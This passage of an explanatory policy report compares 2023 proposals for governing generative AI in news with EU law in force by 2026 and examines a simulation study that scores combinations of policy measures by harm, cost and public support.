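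A ban on a particular product would be easier to justify. The EU already forbids AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. A rule against presenting realistic AI pictures as news photographs would also target something with few legitimate uses, and AP already holds its journalists to a stricter rule. Lawmakers would still have to show that a visible label was not enough. Americans gave low ratings to a government ban on AI in journalism, which suggests that a broad law would also divide the public.

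### Fakes from outside the newsroom

If newsrooms pledged not to use generative AI, or were banned from using it, people elsewhere could still make fakes, such as a video of a politician taking a bribe. Newsrooms would still receive forged videos, press releases with invented quotations, and op-eds that people used chatbots to write.

Journalists in a newsroom that abstains from generative AI still need to know how AI works. AP's new standards include guidance on verifying AI-generated material, and require journalists to identify it clearly and put it in context when it appears in a report. A newsroom that abstains may also want to use detectors. Many are AI systems themselves, but they classify text or images rather than produce them, so using one does not break a promise to publish only human work.

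Avoiding generative AI also can't protect an article after publication, as Gemini's mistakes with Radio France's satire showed. Even if a newspaper writes its articles without it, a chatbot can misquote them to readers who never visit the newspaper's website.

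## How do the proposals compare with formal policy?

By the end of 2026, the EU had turned several of the 2023 proposals into law, usually in a narrower form than participants had suggested. Other proposals exist only in voluntary codes or union contracts, and a few would probably conflict with freedom of expression. This table uses EU policy because the 2023 participants all lived in the EU:

| Proposal | Status at the end of 2026 | Main difference from the proposal |
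|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made content | Law | Text that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for needs no label |
| Watermark AI-made content | Law | Platforms don't have to keep or display the marks |
| Independent oversight | Law | Authorities enforce disclosure and don't judge whether news is true |
| Train people who use AI at work | Law | Employers don't have to guarantee any level of skill |
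| Teach the public to judge news | National policy in some countries | The AI Act's literacy duty doesn't cover readers |
| Ethical guidelines and human review | Official guidance | Codes are voluntary, though the law rewards human review |
| Copyright protection | Law, plus a voluntary code for AI companies | Labelling rules bring authors no income |
| A standards body of companies and civil society | Partly law | The body only gives advice |
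| Support for collective action | Partly law | The law helps groups sue, not protest |
| Keep AI out of political or war coverage | No counterpart in Article 50 | Newsrooms can decide this themselves |
| Restrict AI to vetted people | No counterpart in Article 50 | Anyone may use the software |
| Protect jobs | No counterpart in Article 50 | Some union contracts do this |
| Ban generative AI completely | Probably blocked by fundamental rights | The EU bans only particular kinds of system |
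| Punish false news | Probably blocked by freedom of expression | The EU fines missing labels instead |

Article 50 of the AI Act covers only disclosure, so a proposal without a counterpart there may still appear in other laws, such as national employment law.

### The closest matches

Labelling is the proposal that most closely matches the law, but the 2023 participants were judging a broader rule than the final one. Kieslich and colleagues told them that anyone who used generative AI to create content would have to disclose it clearly and visibly. According to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026), the final rule "does not require a label on everything AI touches". Its editorial exemption would disappoint participants who expected labels to expose machine-written newspaper articles. The final law fits their hopes for labels on deepfakes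 better.

The law matches the proposals less closely on AI literacy. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act's literacy duty. Organisations that supply or use AI must still help their staff learn about it, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level of knowledge, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). A newspaper could probably comply by offering its reporters a decent course, even if some learned little from it.

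### A legal reward for human review

The European Media Freedom Act gives news organisations another reason to check AI-written text. Under Article 18, the largest online platforms must warn a media organisation before removing its content for breaking the platform's rules. They must also explain why and give it 24 hours to reply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* describes the same protection for content that a platform wants to make less visible.

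The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) list what an organisation must declare to the platform to get this protection. It must declare that it is editorially independent of governments and political parties, and that it answers to a national regulator or follows a widely recognised system of self-regulation, such as a press council. It must also declare that it does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

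This gives press council members a practical benefit that most ethics codes don't offer. It also goes further than the AI Act in one respect. A local news site that publishes unreviewed AI match reports can comply with the AI Act by labelling them. But it could not truthfully declare that all its AI content undergoes human review or editorial control, so it would risk losing the protection for its other journalism too.

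The system depends heavily on honesty, because the declaration is mostly a list of boxes to tick and supporting documents are optional. Fact-checkers and other civil society organisations can tell a platform if they suspect a false declaration, and the platform should then seek confirmation from the responsible regulator or self-regulatory body. Platforms must also publish the declarations, so a rival newspaper or a reader could spot a doubtful one.

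According to Digital Watch's *EMFA guidance sets expectations for Big Tech media protections*, the EBU warned that major platforms were still delaying compliance with Article 18 when the Commission published its guidelines in February 2026, six months after the article began to apply.

### What became of the unusual ideas

A few of the 2023 proposals seemed new to the debate over the AI Act, which was still a draft at the time.

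#### Vetted access and subject bans

Article 50 regulates what people must disclose about AI-made content but doesn't restrict who may make it. AI companies may reserve their text watermark detectors for verified experts, which is the closest the rules come to vetted access. This helps people who check content, but it doesn't stop forgers from using image generators.

Article 50 also treats a war report like any other text on a matter of public interest. The EU's outright bans on generative AI apply to particular products, such as systems that make sexual deepfakes, which are easier to define than political journalism.

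AI companies could restrict the use of their models in news and politics without a law, for example by making chatbots refuse to write about elections. In their 2026 simulation study, Barnett and colleagues judged that such restrictions would cost the companies little, but that it was technically infeasible for the companies to stop publishers from using AI to write stories. Companies can't reliably detect whether a paragraph about a flood is for a newspaper or a school essay.

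#### A standards body

One developer proposed an organisation of companies and civil society that would define how AI should behave. The EU now has an Advisory Forum with a similar membership. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* reports that the Commission selected 174 members from civil society, academia and industry, out of more than 700 applications. The forum also has five permanent members, including the EU's agency for fundamental rights and three organisations that write technical standards (FRA, 2026).

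The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board. It can prepare opinions and must meet at least twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Article 67*, but it can't impose standards. It also covers the whole AI Act, from medical devices to policing, so news is a small part of its work.

In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, ECNL, a European organisation that works on civil society law, criticises how long the Commission took to set up the Forum. Member selection ended nine months after applications closed, so the Forum missed the consultations on several sets of guidelines and on the 2026 amendments. Only 36 of the 174 members, about 21 percent, represent organisations registered as non-profit. The share that represents the public may be even lower, because trade associations can also be non-profit.

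#### Collective action

Protest and public campaigns were common in the 2023 stories, while the AI Act focuses on individual rights. Kieslich and colleagues therefore asked how AI policy could support collective action to counter the power of AI.

EU law now does this in one way, through a directive that lets approved organisations, such as consumer groups, sue on behalf of many people at once. The European Commission's *Article 110* reproduces the clause that added the AI Act to the laws this directive covers. The Digital Services Act contains a similar clause, and an annotated copy of its *Article 90* explains that an organisation must be non-profit and have a legitimate interest in the matter.

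A consumer group could, for example, sue a company whose chatbot systematically pretended to be human, even if no single user had lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. But the directive protects people as consumers, so it would do little for journalists who want to stop an employer from replacing them. It also doesn't help people organise a campaign to change readers' minds, like Emily's in the 2023 story.

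#### Jobs

Labelling rules do not protect jobs, and a publisher can lay off its reporters and still comply with Article 50. Barnett and colleagues rated several American proposals about unemployment on a cost scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), with 4 for anything legally or technically infeasible:

| Proposal | Cost |
|---|---|
| Unions force employers to handle AI layoffs fairly | 1.25 |
| Government taxes companies' use of AI | 1.25 |
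| News publishers don't replace journalists with AI | 1.75 |
| Schools retrain displaced workers | 2 |
| Government pays a basic income to people replaced by AI | 3 |
| Government makes it illegal to replace human jobs with AI | 4 |

These ratings count only the cost to whoever has to act. A tax on AI therefore looks cheap, because the ratings include the government's cost of collecting it but not what companies pay.

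### What the participants missed

None of the 2023 participants mentioned the environment, but environmental protection is among the aims in Article 1 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. An aim is much weaker than a duty, however. For instance, readers can't learn from a label on an AI-made picture how much electricity it took to make.

Protection of journalism from platforms is also missing from the twenty remedies in the European survey. Participants worried about fakes that stay online, while Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act also deals with genuine reporting that platforms wrongly remove. A platform that removes suspected fakes more aggressively will probably remove more real footage by mistake.

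### Should the law punish false news?

Many of the Americans who rated proposals wanted penalties for false or manipulative content. Average agreement was 5.35 out of 7 for making it illegal to misrepresent facts with AI, 5.73 for fining publishers over fake news, 5.80 for legal action against news organisations that spread it, and 6.08 for making it a crime to manipulate someone using AI. In 2026, Barnett and colleagues judged that none of the four was viable. They argue that a democratic government can't punish the spread of fake news without restricting freedom of speech and the press.

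The case for penalties is that the other measures do little to stop deliberate liars. Someone who forges a recording to swing an election will not label it, join a press council or attend a media literacy course. If forgers face no punishment, the rules mostly burden honest publishers.

The case against penalties for false news depends on who decides what is false. Suppose a newspaper publishes a leaked document about a minister, and the ministry calls it a forgery. If the newspaper could be fined for false news, its editor might withdraw an accurate story rather than spend two years proving it in court. The danger is greatest when the authority that imposes the fine answers to that minister. Barnett and colleagues warned of this kind of abuse in 2025, saying that penalties could lead to mass censorship.

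Independent courts and a requirement to prove deliberate deception would make the law harder to abuse. But they would also make it slower, and a false story can influence an election within days.

The EU's labelling rules avoid much of this problem because a fine depends on how someone made the content and whether they disclosed it. An official doesn't have to decide whether a minister took a bribe, only whether a realistic video of it was AI-made and unlabelled. But this also means that Article 50 doesn't prohibit falsehoods that are correctly labelled.

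The Media Freedom Act takes a similar approach. Platforms must decide whether to accept an outlet's declaration based on what the outlet declares, such as its independence and editorial standards, not on whether they object to its content. Propaganda outlets could still abuse the system, which is partly why the European Commission gives fact-checkers a role in reviewing declarations.

### Weighing harm, cost and public support

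Even among feasible proposals, a government can't do everything at once. Barnett and colleagues built a simulation that looks for good combinations of measures against three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. It gives each combination a score:

F = αM − βC + γD

- **M** is the expected reduction in harm. An AI model rewrites three stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A model then rates each version from 1 to 5 for severity and for magnitude, meaning how many people the harm affects. The fall in severity counts for 65 percent of M and the fall in magnitude for 35 percent.
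- **C** is the total cost of the measures. The researchers rated each measure themselves on the scale from 1 to 4, and a single rating of 4 was enough to rule it out.
- **D** is average public support. For each measure, the researchers multiplied the Americans' average priority score, which could reach 3, by their average agreement score, which could reach 7. The highest possible result is therefore 21.
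- **α, β and γ** are weights that express how much each of these matters. They add up to 1.

If severity fell from 4.5 to 3 and magnitude from 4 to 3, for example, M would be 0.65 × 1.5 + 0.35 × 1, or about 1.3. Total cost can be much larger because it adds up many measures, so the researchers put all the numbers on a common scale, based on how far each lay from the average of 1,000 random combinations.

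#### Two proposals

The following scores come from the full list of measures against political manipulation:

| Proposal | Priority | Agreement | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News publishers should be transparent about any use of AI in stories | 2.80 | 6.75 | 18.90 | 1 |
| Government should take legal action against news organisations spreading fake news | 2.40 | 5.80 | 13.92 | 4 (nonviable) |

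A shorter table of examples in the paper lists the first proposal with a support score of 19.74. This seems to be a mistake, because in the full list that score belongs to a different proposal, that technology companies be transparent about their data, and the text ranks publishers' transparency second.

Transparency by publishers does well in the simulation because it costs little and is popular. Legal action also has fairly high support, but the simulation excludes it whenever cost is given any weight.

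The formula favours short lists because it adds up costs but averages support, so adding a second good measure can lower the score. If schools also teach digital literacy, which has a support score of 18.04 and a cost of 3, total cost rises from 1 to 4 and average support falls slightly, from 18.90 to 18.47. The larger package then scores higher only if the stories become much less harmful.

#### Searching through two billion combinations

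The list for political manipulation contains 31 measures, each of which can be included or left out, so there are 2³¹ possible combinations, or about 2.1 billion. Removing the nine nonviable measures leaves 2²² combinations, or about 4.2 million, and testing all of these would require more than 12 million rewritten stories.

The researchers used a genetic algorithm instead, a search method modelled on evolution:

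1. The program creates a starting group of random combinations, 201 of them for political manipulation, and scores each one.
2. It selects pairs of combinations as parents, giving those with higher scores a better chance.
3. In 80 percent of cases, the parents exchange some of their measures to form two new combinations.
4. Each measure in a new combination has a 3 percent chance of switching in or out at random.
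5. The three best combinations pass unchanged into the next round, and the program repeats the process until it stops finding improvements.

This method finds good combinations but not necessarily the best one. A run took a couple of days and cost between $60 and $180.

#### Results

The weights made a large difference to how many measures the simulation selected:

| What counts | Weights (α, β, γ) | Average number of measures | Fall in severity |
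|---|---|---|---|
| Everything equally | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm only | 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |
| Mostly harm | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm and cost | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm and support | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| Mostly support | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| Mostly cost | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |

With equal weights, the simulation never selected more than two measures. For political manipulation, it selected only one: transparency from technology companies about how they collect and use data. This measure had the highest public support, but it seems unlikely to stop someone from forging a video of a candidate.

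Three well-chosen measures reduced severity almost as much as 11 did. A government might reasonably conclude that it should implement a few measures properly. Another possible explanation is that the model rewriting the stories gave them similar endings regardless of how many measures it had to include.

When the simulation ignored cost, 67 percent of runs selected at least one nonviable measure. That percentage is imprecise because it comes from few runs, and the numbers in the paper imply eight out of 12. The result still supports asking experts, because a search guided only by harm and popularity will readily select measures that are illegal or impossible.

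Having publishers fact-check all stories was the only measure listed for all three harms. It appeared in 38 percent of the simulation's final combinations for political manipulation, 44 percent for unemployment and 63 percent for sensationalism.

### How far to trust the simulation

The simulation measures how harmful a story seems, not what a policy would do. In one story about political manipulation, a false headline claims that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight, and a labourer named John considers trying it. The rewritten version assumes eight measures, one of which is that publishers fact-check all stories. The headline still appears, now marked as AI-enhanced, and John merely finds such stories tempting. A language model wrote this version, in which fact-checking fails, and another model might have written one in which an editor deletes the headline.

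The ratings also come from an AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, used in place of human raters. In the original data, people agreed very little with each other, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Barnett and colleagues therefore had 109 more Americans rate 18 stories, with about 36 ratings per story. The model's scores followed the average human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for magnitude, but the test was small and averages can hide strong disagreement between raters.

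The estimated benefits are probably too high. In an earlier study where people rated stories with and without Article 50, severity fell by 0.38 on average, compared with 1.28 here for only one or two measures. Some difference is expected because the simulation selected measures for their scores. But it also rewrote the stories for every combination and kept the highest scores, which favours combinations whose stories happened to score well.

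The expert panel consisted of the four researchers themselves. They have expertise in law, policy, journalism and AI, but they agreed only moderately in their ratings, and any one of them could veto a proposal. Some results are hard to reconcile:

- Publishers' fact-checking of all stories has a high cost of 3, but a government order that publishers and technology companies check facts costs only 1, because the government would not do the checking.
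- A government campaign about the harms of AI costs 1 on the list for political manipulation, but a national campaign about the harms of AI-generated news is nonviable on the list for sensationalism.
- The panel ruled it nonviable for news publishers to ban AI in generating stories, although some newsrooms have already done so.

The researchers call the study a proof of concept and recommend that policymakers use representative samples of the public and their own panels of experts.

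### Are labels on social media impossible?

At least one panel member also judged it infeasible for social media companies to label AI-generated posts, a proposal that scored 6.75 out of 7 for agreement. According to the paper, this is because nobody can currently identify all AI-generated content. This is a good objection to a law requiring platforms to label every such post, because platforms would miss unmarked fakes and sometimes label real photographs as AI-generated.

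The EU's rules don't require this, because they put the duty on AI companies and professional users, who know where the content came from. Platforms can also label some posts without identifying all of them, as LinkedIn and Pinterest already do.

The panel also ruled out a government requirement to label any use of AI in journalism, but rated voluntary labelling by publishers at the lowest possible cost. EU law falls between the two because it requires a label but includes an editorial exemption. A policymaker who dropped every proposal that one expert had vetoed would not have considered that compromise.
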